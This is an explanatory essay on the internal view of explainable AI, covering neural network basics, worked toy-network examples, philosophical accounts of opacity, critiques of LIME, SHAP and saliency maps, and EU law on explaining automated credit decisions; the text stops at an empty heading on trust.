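# The internal view of explainability: opening the black box of neural networks

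## Why a neural network is called a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. Neural networks, the technology behind today's image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, are the standard example in computing. The research field that tries to make such systems and their outputs understandable is called explainable AI, or XAI. The internal view is one position within XAI. It holds that explaining an AI system means making its inner workings understandable: which internal states the system has, what those states stand for, and how they produce the output. An external explanation uses only the inputs and outputs and does not describe what happens between them.

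The internal view is both a research programme and a philosophical position. Engineers disagree about how much of the programme is feasible for networks with billions of parts, and some philosophers doubt that the reasons for an output are inside the network at all. Following either dispute requires knowing what a network consists of, and the parts are simple.

### Neurons, layers and weights

A neural network is a long calculation done in stages. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input as numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or a person's income. Each later layer receives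 the outputs of the layer before it, and the last one produces the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

A neural network's weights are numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and after training they stay the same whatever the input. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, so they change from one input to the next.

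A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to work through by hand. Call it network A:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Suppose both inputs are 1. The first hidden neuron computes 1 + 1 = 2. The second computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. If each input can be 0 or 1, there are only four cases:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
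| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All the weights of network A can be described in one sentence: the network counts the inputs that are 1 and subtracts two if both are, so it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. The hidden neurons can also be interpreted, with the activation h1 giving the count and h2 indicating that both inputs are 1.

Someone chose the weights of network A by hand, but in practice engineers set weights through training. They start with random weights, feed in an example, and measure how far the output is from the one they want. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the better direction. After many rounds, the outputs are good. People write the training procedure, but nobody decides what a given hidden neuron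 is for.

Large language models use a type of network called a transformer. The network receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of activations. A step called attention adds some information from earlier positions to each position, and then ordinary layers of neurons process each position separately. The network repeats these two steps dozens of times and ends with a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the training text gets a high probability.

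### Lucie's credit score

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a person who gets all the numbers but no explanation. Lucie applies for a mortgage on her bank's website. She enters her financial history and gives the bank access to her social media accounts, and within minutes the bank rejects her application, with no human involved in the decision. A neural network called SmartCredit has calculated her credit score as 550, which counts as very poor.

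The bank is open with Lucie about how the network works. It shows her a diagram with 10 layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections (9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456, if every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer). It explains that SmartCredit was trained on millions of old cases, adjusting its weights until its outputs came close to the scores that human assessors had given. With other training data, the same program could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation or favourite films. The bank also shows her the network processing her own case, from an input of about 100,000 integers, through the activations in each layer, to an output of 550. Lucie has seen the weights, the training history and the activations, but she still does not know why she cannot have the loan.

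She asks the bank three questions. First, she asks what the output 550 means, and the bank readily answers that it is a credit score representing how creditworthy she is. Second, she asks what makes it mean that. The network's layout cannot settle this, since the same layout could have been used to make guesses about films, so the bank points to the training history. Third, she asks which other meaningful considerations inside SmartCredit led to the result.

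The bank cannot answer Lucie's third question. She points at a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output list begins with 13,483, and asks what that number has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that the number has nothing in particular to do with it, and that it can learn something only from the network as a whole. Lucie then asks an easier question, whether the decision was due to her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these appears in the input, but it cannot tell her how SmartCredit weighs them, because the calculation is too long and complicated for anyone to follow. Even a person who could hold all the numbers in mind might gain no insight from them.

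The same question is easy to answer for network A, where an h1 of 2 means that two inputs are on. Supporters of the internal view expect a similar answer for 13,483, or for some pattern spread over many neurons, since a network may store more properties than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Cappelen and Dever instead look for the meaning outside the network, in its history and its relations to the world.

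Anyone who holds a real network's weights can inspect its computation in full and still not understand it. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, points out that every step a network computes on an input is explicit and could in theory be printed out, but there are too many steps for a person to grasp. Human reasoning is harder to inspect. Søgaard imagines a doctor who, by coincidence, has only seen sleep apnea in patients with bushy eyebrows, and who diagnoses it in another such patient. Nobody can print out her reasoning to check whether the eyebrows influenced her, and she may not know herself.

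Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers the term "glass box". "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he said in the Harvard interview *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. The speaker in AI3SD's recorded talk *Interpreting opacity* found it puzzling that designers know everything that goes on within their networks and still describe them as inexplicable. Part of the explanation is that people use "opaque" for several different conditions.

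### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms such as those used for spam filtering, fraud detection and credit scoring. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret. The people it affects may lack the technical training to read it. Or the opacity may come from the nature and scale of machine learning itself, because training optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once and the result does not match the way humans reason and interpret. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls these intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity, and complains that public debate has often conflated them.

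The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A disclosure law can end secrecy, and an expert witness can read code on behalf of a layperson. Neither would help Lucie, because her bank withholds nothing and, like her, cannot say how SmartCredit weighed her income. The conditions often occur together. When a company keeps a commercial model's weights private, outsiders cannot inspect the model, and the company's own researchers can inspect it but still face its complexity. The internal view addresses only the complexity.

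### Which knowledge is missing

Philosophers were arguing about this sort of complexity before deep learning became common, because computer simulations raised the same difficulty. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, coined the term "epistemic opacity" for it. Under his 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a moment, so research can reduce it. The definition does not specify which elements are relevant. They could be SmartCredit's weights and activations, all of which Lucie has been shown, or the considerations that counted for and against her, none of which she has. The internal view amounts to a claim that such considerations exist and that people can list them.

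Humphreys did not think that opacity makes a method worthless. A post on Crooked Timber (2026), an academic group blog, applies this point to neural networks. Some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials, were inscrutable in practice, but physicists used them anyway. A network's inscrutability is therefore not, by itself, an objection to using it as a source of knowledge. Humphreys went further and held that where opacity cannot be eliminated, computational science must stop insisting on transparency.

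Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thought that conclusion was premature and also criticized Humphreys for describing the problem as computations too fast for people to follow. She objected that speed cannot be what matters, since even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Humphreys had also suggested that slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step would make it transparent. For a long program, that examination could take more than a lifetime. Someone who did finish it might still not know how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result, which is Lucie's position as she watches the numbers cascade.

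Creel divides transparency into three kinds of knowledge. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program actually ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data. Opacity is the lack of any of these, and people can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, knew which model they wanted to compute but lacked structural transparency. They had to run the model in two standard software packages and compare the results to find coding errors that their community had missed. When cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, studying the algorithm or the code won't reveal the fault, because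 it occurred during the run.

Neural networks mostly lack functional transparency. Creel notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the network learns. Engineers know the first in detail. Given the weights and an input, they can also trace the response of every neuron, at least in a smaller network. But they do not know how the learned algorithm produces its result, or why one network sorts images differently from another. For network A, the missing explanation would be the sentence about counting the inputs and subtracting two. Nobody has such a sentence for SmartCredit, and a reasonably short one may not exist.

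### Where the opacity comes from

Søgaard further divided functional opacity by what experts cannot explain. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a certain output from a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from the training data. A doctor can likewise justify a diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

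Søgaard then asked which properties of networks cause each kind of opacity. Other writers had blamed five: networks are large, they compute with continuous values, they are nonlinear (their outputs are not just weighted sums of their inputs), their hidden parts have no defined meaning, and they train on small batches of data in a particular order. His test is to add one of these properties to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), and see whether the model becomes opaque.

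Nonlinearity by itself does not make a network a black box. He gives the example of a chain of two rules. In the first, f is 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise. In the second, the output is 4f + 3 if f is above 15, and x otherwise. A patient reader can work out that the chain returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there up to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. Network A is also easy to read, even though it is nonlinear and has hidden neurons.

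A neural network's size makes it a black box. No one could follow a decision tree with a million nested rules, even though each rule is simple, and modern language models have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Size also makes it hard to tell whether two networks compute the same function, because even ten interchangeable units can be arranged in more than 3.5 million orders without changing the result.

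The most contested of the five is the lack of defined meaning. Several philosophers hold that networks are opaque because hidden neurons have no inherent meaning, which is close to what the bank told Lucie. Søgaard answers that science uses many compound quantities, such as mass, which is volume multiplied by density, and nobody finds an equation opaque for including them. He argues that a hidden neuron is likewise a mixture of input variables, hard to understand only when it mixes too many. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists know what mass is for and why it deserves a name. Nobody has worked this out for the neuron with the output 13,483, and the size of the network alone does not show whether anyone could. Søgaard grants that he has no proof that size is the only cause of inference-opacity. His evidence is that he found no small inference-opaque model in the literature.

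Training-opacity has a different source: the order in which the data arrive. If engineers train two identical copies of a network on the same examples in different orders, different examples will shape the two results. Even a network with only two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order. Søgaard compares explaining a network's training to explaining how someone became the person they are now, which would take a complete record of past events. Some learning methods avoid this problem because they provably reach the same result in any order, but neural networks generally do not. The internal view mainly concerns inference, and a researcher could in principle explain what a network's weights do without knowing how training produced them.

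Philosophers are still working on these distinctions. Raleigh and Knoks (2025) examine the notion of opacity in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart considers the related question of whether a deep network can help people understand the phenomena it predicts, which is different from understanding the network itself.

If size is the obstacle, the remedy is some kind of summary, and a summary has a price. Engineers can sometimes delete 19 out of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network with a million weights then still has 50,000. Going much further means leaving things out, as it does for anyone who has to retell *The Lord of the Rings* on one page. Søgaard writes the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

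Σ ℓ(yᵃ, yᵒ) + λ · (number of nonzero parameters in the summary)

Here yᵒ is the original network's output on an example, and yᵃ is the output of the smaller model that summarizes it. The function ℓ measures how much the two outputs differ, the sum runs over all the examples, and λ sets the weight of brevity relative to accuracy.

The formula compares only outputs. The rule "output 0 if the two inputs are equal, and 1 otherwise" agrees with network A in all four cases, so it would get a perfect score for accuracy, but it doesn't count anything or subtract two.

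## What it means to explain a system from the inside

The rule "output 0 if the two inputs are equal, and 1 otherwise" predicts network A perfectly as long as each input is 0 or 1, but it does not explain network A in the sense of the internal view. On that view, an explanation must cite states inside the system, give the causal role those states actually had in producing the output, and be understandable to a person.

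Network A has an explanation of this kind, in which h1 counts the inputs that are 1 and h2 makes the network subtract two when both are 1. Anyone can check the causal part with an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal state and observing the output. When both inputs are 1, setting h2 to 0 and leaving the rest of the network alone changes the output from 0 to 2.

An explanation has to cite internal states, because otherwise the equality rule, or any other summary that fits the recorded outputs, would be enough. It also has to get the causes right, because otherwise researchers could present parts that have no effect on the output as important. Suppose network A had an extra hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), with a weight of 0 on its connection to the output. Its activations would be easy to read, since it is active only when the first input is larger than the second,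 but deleting it would never change an output. Finally, someone has to be able to understand the explanation. Otherwise Lucie's bank would already have given her one, since the numbers it showed her include every internal state of SmartCredit.

An accurate explanation of what causes a large network's behavior is rarely easy to follow. Much of the philosophical disagreement is about how inaccurate an explanation can be and still count as an explanation.

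### Same outputs, different insides

Another small network shows why the inside matters even when the outputs look right. Call it network B:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

One hidden neuron measures how far x1 exceeds x2, and the other measures how far x2 exceeds x1. At most one of them is above zero, so the output is the size of the difference between the inputs.

| x1 | x2 | Network A | Network B |
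|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

An observer who has seen only the first four rows cannot tell the networks apart, but someone who knows their internal workings can work out the last two rows without running either network.

The observer could also try (2, 0). That is easy with two inputs, but SmartCredit takes about 100,000 integers, and nobody can try every combination. Some applicant will eventually supply a combination that no test covered. An account of how the system works inside may then predict its output, which the recorded behaviour does not determine.

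An account of a network's internals helps with a new case only if it is right about that case too. As long as the inputs are 0 or 1, an h2 of 1 means that both inputs are 1. On (2, 0), h2 is also 1, although the second input is 0. A person who remembered only the label "both inputs are on", and not the arithmetic, would misread the network on this new input.

### Internal and external explanation

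*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the public sector, distinguishes internal explanation from external, or post hoc, explanation. An internal explanation makes a system's components and their relationships understandable. An external explanation captures important features of the system's observable behaviour, for instance by varying the inputs or by building a simpler model that imitates the outputs.

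Leslie also distinguishes two aims of internal explanation. One is to understand the system as a whole. The other is what he calls engineering insight, a partial understanding of vectors, layers or other parts that helps people see why the system behaves as it does and how to improve it. He doubts that complex models can be understood as a whole, because the explanation would have to be simple enough for people to follow and complicated enough to capture everything the model does. Engineering insight avoids this problem because it can grow step by step.

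Attempts to understand a whole network often approximate it with a more readable model, such as a decision tree, using a technique called rule extraction. By the three demands above, the tree is an internal explanation only if its branches correspond to something in the network. If it only gives similar outputs, it is an external explanation that covers the whole network's behavior.

The best-known external method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), has the narrower aim of explaining one decision at a time. For a rejected loan application, LIME makes many copies with altered details, such as salary or debt, and runs the original network on each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application. The linear model's coefficients, presented as a chart, show which features counted for or against approval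 in applications like this one.

This can expose serious faults. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies. Using LIME revealed, without anyone examining a hidden neuron, that the classifier was relying on snow in the background, which happened to appear with wolves in the training pictures.

The result depends on how near a copy must be to count, and as Leslie notes, nobody has a settled way of choosing this. For example, suppose network A's input is (1, 0) and the copies are the four combinations of 0 and 1. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is a constant ½, and neither input has any importance. If a copy with one changed input counts half as much as the original, and a copy with two changed inputs a quarter as much, the best fit becomes 4/9 + x1/3 − x2/3, so the first input raises the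 output and the second lowers it. The explanation changes although the network is the same, and network B would give identical results in both calculations because it has the same outputs on all four copies.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It measures how much the output changes when a feature joins a set of other features, repeats this for every possible set, and takes a weighted average. With 15 features there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, so the software usually approximates the result. A network cannot run without one of its inputs, so SHAP replaces a missing input with a value from other cases in the data. Leslie objects that this treats features as independent, so the method can miss interactions between them.

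Averaging can also hide an input's effect on the output. Suppose both inputs of network A are 1, and 0 is the stand-in value. Adding the first input on its own raises the output by 1, and adding it after the second lowers the output by 1. These changes average to 0, and the same holds for the second input. SHAP therefore gives both inputs a score of 0, although switching off either one would change the output.

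A counterfactual explanation would state that change. It identifies a difference in the input that would have led to another result, such as "with no late card payments, the score would have been 640". Leslie values these explanations because they can show people what to do next. But there may be many such changes, and choosing among them can look arbitrary, as it does for network A, where switching off either input works equally well. The method also assumes that the system is opaque, so it is poorly suited to finding harmful interactions deep within it.

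Saliency maps are harder to classify, because many of them use information from inside the network. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that mattered most to the output. One method computes gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes another, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts at the output and works backward one layer at a time, using the weights and activations to divide responsibility for the output among each layer's units, until it reaches the pixels.

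In both cases the finished map shows only pixels. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, therefore counts saliency maps among post hoc explanations, which can be informative without revealing the mechanism. For a plain gradient map, access to the network's internals is mostly a convenience, since someone could get nearly the same numbers by slightly changing one pixel at a time and recording the output. Two networks that compute the same function also have the same gradients, even if their internals differ. Layer-wise relevance propagation does follow the network's own connections, but the heatmap doesn't show what the units along the way represent. Researchers have also devised tests of whether a given map reflects what the network learned.

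### What a person has to be able to do

Calling an explanation graspable means little until someone specifies what grasping it involves. Lipton complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished three properties that "transparent" might refer to: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Network A takes less than a minute. At one multiplication per second, SmartCredit's roughly 150,000 connections would take more than 40 hours, and a language model with 100 billion parameters would take over 3,000 years. Lipton notes that a decision tree may be enormous while each prediction passes through only a few of its branches, so a person might follow a single decision without being able to survey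 the whole model.

A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns against taking such explanations at face value, because the meaning of a weight can depend on which other features the model includes. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

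Lipton uses the term "algorithmic transparency" to describe training. Training a linear model is proven to reach a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for modern deep networks. Other writers have since applied the term to the trained model instead. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses it for the procedure that produces an output, such as finding the most similar known case and copying its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise defines it by the path from input to output.

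The shift changes what follows from calling a model simulatable. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That is false if "algorithmically transparent" has Lipton's meaning. Anyone can simulate Søgaard's network with two weights, but if nobody recorded the order of its training examples, nobody can explain how it got those weights. It is also doubtful that every simulatable model is decomposable, since a person could calculate the output of a tiny model with three anonymous inputs without knowing what any of its parts meant.

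The internal view requires some form of decomposability, though the meaningful parts may turn out to be patterns across many neurons. It does not require full simulatability, which would rule out every large network. Lipton concluded that no class of model is inherently transparent, since a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. He also noted that humans are not transparent in any of the three ways.

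Zednik starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity and argues that different elements of a process are relevant to different people who want explanations. He sorts their questions using the levels of analysis in David Marr's 1982 account of explanation in cognitive science. At the computational level, people ask what a system does and why that behaviour fits its environment. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the system produces that behaviour, through which intermediate states and steps. At the implementational level, they ask where in the physical machinery those steps take place.

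Zednik observes that people can answer the what and why questions by "looking out" at the environment, and need to look inside the system only to answer how and where. His example is a well-known and probably invented story about a network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. To understand why it sorted the pictures as it did, one needs to know about the clouds, which a heatmap of the input would probably reveal.

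On this account, not everyone needs an explanation of a system's internals. Zednik thinks a loan applicant mostly needs answers to why questions, such as whether a low income led to the rejection. Engineers need answers to how questions, because they have to change the system. Lucie doesn't fit this division well, because she wanted to know which considerations inside SmartCredit had counted. Zednik's own example suggests why an applicant might care. He imagines a risk assessor that combines its inputs into learned categories resembling character traits and classes a past victim of a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy. A list of influential inputs would include the old transactions but not the category "foolhardy".

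Networks can produce the same output in different ways. Zednik discusses work by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) on networks that read sums from left to right, such as (5−((2−3)+7)). A network might work out each bracket as it closes, in which case it would hold 2 − 3 = −1 after reading the 3. Or it might keep a running total and flip the signs as needed, in which case it would hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at that point. Both strategies give the final answer −1. The researchers trained small additional networks to read the intermediate value from the hidden activations, and the readings fitted the running total better. Zednik points out that this method has a weakness, because reading a value from the activations does not give anyone a way to change the network's behaviour. The result is therefore evidence about what the network represents, but it does not show whether the network uses that information.

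A mechanistic explanation goes further by identifying the parts of a system, what each part does and how their organisation produces the behaviour. The account of h1 and h2 is a mechanistic explanation of network A. Cognitive scientists try to explain the mind this way by locating the steps of a process in neurons or brain regions. Zednik warns that the steps often do not match the physical boundaries, and that one step may be spread over many parts. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, faces the same difficulty. A readable neuron would be one part of a mechanism, and a researcher would still have to find out what the other parts do with its output.

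In the philosophy of science, an explanation traditionally has to be true. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that nobody can meet this condition for a black box model, because people cannot trace its successes and failures to particular causal paths in the hidden layers. He recommends aiming instead for understanding, which can involve some falsehood. For example, a subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels so that passengers can use it, but it has to get the lines, stations and interchanges right.

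Páez's case for giving up on true explanations is weaker than his case for maps. He argues partly that many networks involve randomness in data selection and training, which makes it hard to explain how a network came to have its weights. But once the weights are fixed, anyone who has them can record every step of an ordinary run. His argument does not settle whether people can find causal paths among those steps, which is a question for experiment.

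Still, Páez does not think that every useful tool provides understanding. He classes LIME and saliency maps as merely functional because they show how outputs vary but not the computation behind them. (Researchers make some saliency maps by covering parts of an image and running the network again.) A user who tinkers with inputs collects weakly supported generalisations. For Páez, someone who understands a decision can answer what-if questions from knowledge of how the model works, so understanding a single decision requires some understanding of the model. The first four rows of the table support him because they show what happens when an input changes from 1 to 0 but give no basis for predicting what happens when it is 2.

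### Do post hoc explanations only rationalize?

People sometimes give a plausible reason for an action when the real cause was something else. Critics suspect that LIME and similar methods produce plausible but false explanations of what machines do. Babic and colleagues (2021), whom Fleisher quotes, call the apparent benefit "fool's gold" and warn of "ersatz understanding". In Fleisher's reconstruction, they argue that the explanatory model computes a different function from the original and doesn't match its outputs perfectly, and that an explanation with both faults probably gives no significant understanding.

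Fleisher accepts both faults as unavoidable, since a readable model that matched the black box perfectly could simply replace it. But he denies that these faults show a lack of understanding, because scientists routinely use models that have both. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It falsely treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects this, but a student who learns the simpler law still understands something new about gases. Biologists likewise use a model that assumes asexual reproduction and an infinite population to explain why vampire bats share food.

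Such deliberate falsehoods, or idealizations, are useful in science because they make a model simple enough to reason with. They also show which factors make no important difference, as when the ideal gas law treats the attraction between molecules as zero, and they leave out some real causes so that people can concentrate on one pattern. Fleisher finds parallels in LIME, whose linear models a person could calculate on paper and whose image explanations grey out the regions that hardly affected the prediction. He concedes that it is trivial to invent a model that is simple and wrong, so simplicity counts in a model's favour only when the model also predicts well.

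The analogy shows that a false model can sometimes give understanding, but it is less reassuring about any particular LIME report. Scientists know when the gas law breaks down, while people who receive a chart about a loan decision seldom know how far from their own case it holds. Páez quotes a warning from Mittelstadt and colleagues (2019) that a local approximation can mislead people who do not understand its limits. Fleisher's reply also concerns a different kind of understanding from the one Babic and colleagues found missing, which was an understanding of inner workings. LIME may well help someone understand why an application failed, in terms of debt and income, without showing what happened between input and output.

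The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) gives an example where that gap matters. A model that predicts loan defaults might use an applicant's age even though age has no relationship with default, because subtracting the effects of age from another variable makes that variable a better predictor. LIME would then mark age as important. That would be correct, since the model does use age, but a reader would naturally conclude that the model rates applicants of a certain age as risky. To see that age serves only as a correction, the reader would have to know how the model combines it with the other variables.

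Afroogh and colleagues want the field to abandon post hoc explanations meant to win users' trust. Their most formal argument concerns proxy models, the simpler models that stand in for a black box. If a proxy captured the original's workings faithfully and completely, the original would no longer be a black box, and the proxy would be superfluous. If the proxy falls short, its relationship to the original is opaque. Explaining that relationship would take another model, which would need another, and so on without end. Afroogh and colleagues compare the result to Russell's paradox, the contradiction in set theory about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

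The argument does not establish everything the comparison suggests. A proxy that made a network fully understandable would have succeeded, and people could then stop using it without contradiction. An incomplete proxy does not always require another model, either. People can measure how often its outputs agree with those of the original and use it within those limits, much as they use the gas law. The conclusion also follows partly from how Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI, since their definition makes its proxies either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

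Their other dilemma is more serious, and it also applies to the internal view, whose explanations have to be both accurate and understandable. Deep explanations follow the real computation but overwhelm most people, while superficial ones are easy to understand but misrepresent it. Afroogh and colleagues still recommend research on the inside of networks, which they call model-centered interpretability, as a tool for developers who debug and steer models, though they note that it currently provides only partial explanations. For everyone else, they would rely on experts who verify a system's performance, as doctors relied on tests of acetaminophen for decades without fully understanding how it works.

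Another option is to avoid black boxes altogether. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are readable by design. In one of her examples, which Afroogh and colleagues retell, an explanation method gave almost the same explanation for why a picture of a dog might be labeled "husky" as for why it might be labeled "flute". A readable model, such as a short decision tree, is its own explanation. According to Fleisher's account of her argument, such models are often about as accurate as deep networks.

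Companies already do this in credit scoring. Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, says it uses logistic regression partly because people can interpret it. The inputs include the debt ratio, the average age of accounts and the number of late payments. If SmartCredit had worked this way, the bank could have told Lucie how much her late payments counted. A drawback of this readability is that people who know the factors can improve their scores without becoming any more able to repay, for example by asking for higher credit limits without spending more.

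A readable model also has to stay small. Leslie points out that a linear model with 10,000 features is no longer easy to understand, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* keeps its decision trees shallow for the same reason. Many developers believe that deep networks are clearly more accurate at visual recognition, games and translation. If they are right, a readable replacement would perform worse at those tasks, and anyone who wants both that accuracy and an understanding of how the model works inside has to study a network that nobody designed to be read.

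## The reasons given for opening the box

People give different reasons for studying the inside of a neural network, which is slow work because networks aren't designed to be read. Rejected applicants want grounds to object. Governments want the public to trust AI, doctors want to know when to rely on a diagnosis, and engineers want to find faults before they do harm. Scientists hope to learn from networks that outperform them, and some AI developers worry that a model's past behaviour may not reliably predict what it will do next. Several of these groups could get what they need without looking inside a network.

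### Contesting a decision

Lucie has a real counterpart in Austria. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness too low. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating. The information it gave her included a score that suggested very good credit and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had equal weighting. The company claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

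CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Exceptions apply, for instance, where a contract makes such a decision necessary or the person has consented, but they can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. That phrase comes from recital 71, in the preamble, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

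In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must explain to people "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, because they cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company has this duty however complex the calculation is. The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation, so Lucie's bank would have failed in its duty even though it showed her everything.

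An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that CK receive the data about her that the company processed, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. These disclosures suit a points system, in which an address or an age adds a fixed number of points, but are poorly suited to a neural network, in which the effect of an address can depend on all the other inputs.

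The Court did not make that list a minimum. It suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, which would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the ruling, describes the duty slightly more broadly, saying that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

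Under the words "actually applied", a company still cannot invent a plausible explanation, and a simple model that imitates the original badly would presumably fail too. But a counterfactual can be fully accurate about the output and contain no information about the steps between input and output, so European law, as the Court reads it, does not require an internal explanation.

An internal explanation could help someone like CK on one point. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. A network that never receives an applicant's ethnicity might compute something close to it from her address and her contacts. Tests that change one input at a time could easily miss this. Comparing results across ethnic groups could expose a difference in treatment, but it wouldn't show whether the network had computed something close to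 ethnicity or had picked up on something else that differs between the groups.

The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for high-risk systems, a class that includes most credit scoring. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions and to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 entitles people affected by a decision to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already gives them that right. Neither article requires anyone to explain what a hidden neuron does. Under Article 86, a bank could explain the system's role by saying that it automatically rejects anyone with a score below 600.

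An amending law has also postponed the high-risk duties, which include Article 13, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It is less clear when people can first rely on Article 86, because the Act places it among the remedies rather than the duties on high-risk systems, but it covers only decisions that involve those systems.

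Some legal scholars doubt that the law should demand explanations at all. Babic and Cohen (2024), who co-wrote the earlier paper that called such explanations "fool's gold", argue that a legal requirement makes sense only if explanations can help people plan, reveal the actual reasons behind a decision, and support moral and legal judgments about it. They think the prevailing methods often do none of these things, and possibly cannot.

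Success on the internal view would supply the actual reasons, or at least the actual causes, but not the moral judgment. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activations in SmartCredit that tracks fans of French film and showed that it had lowered Lucie's score. She would know what had counted against her, but not whether it should have. *Justifiability and AI* defends justifiability, rather than explainability, as a goal for AI. It uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of acting. To justify Lucie's rejection, the bank would need evidence about borrowers, such as whether people with her contacts default more often, and an argument that it is fair to use that evidence.

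### Trust

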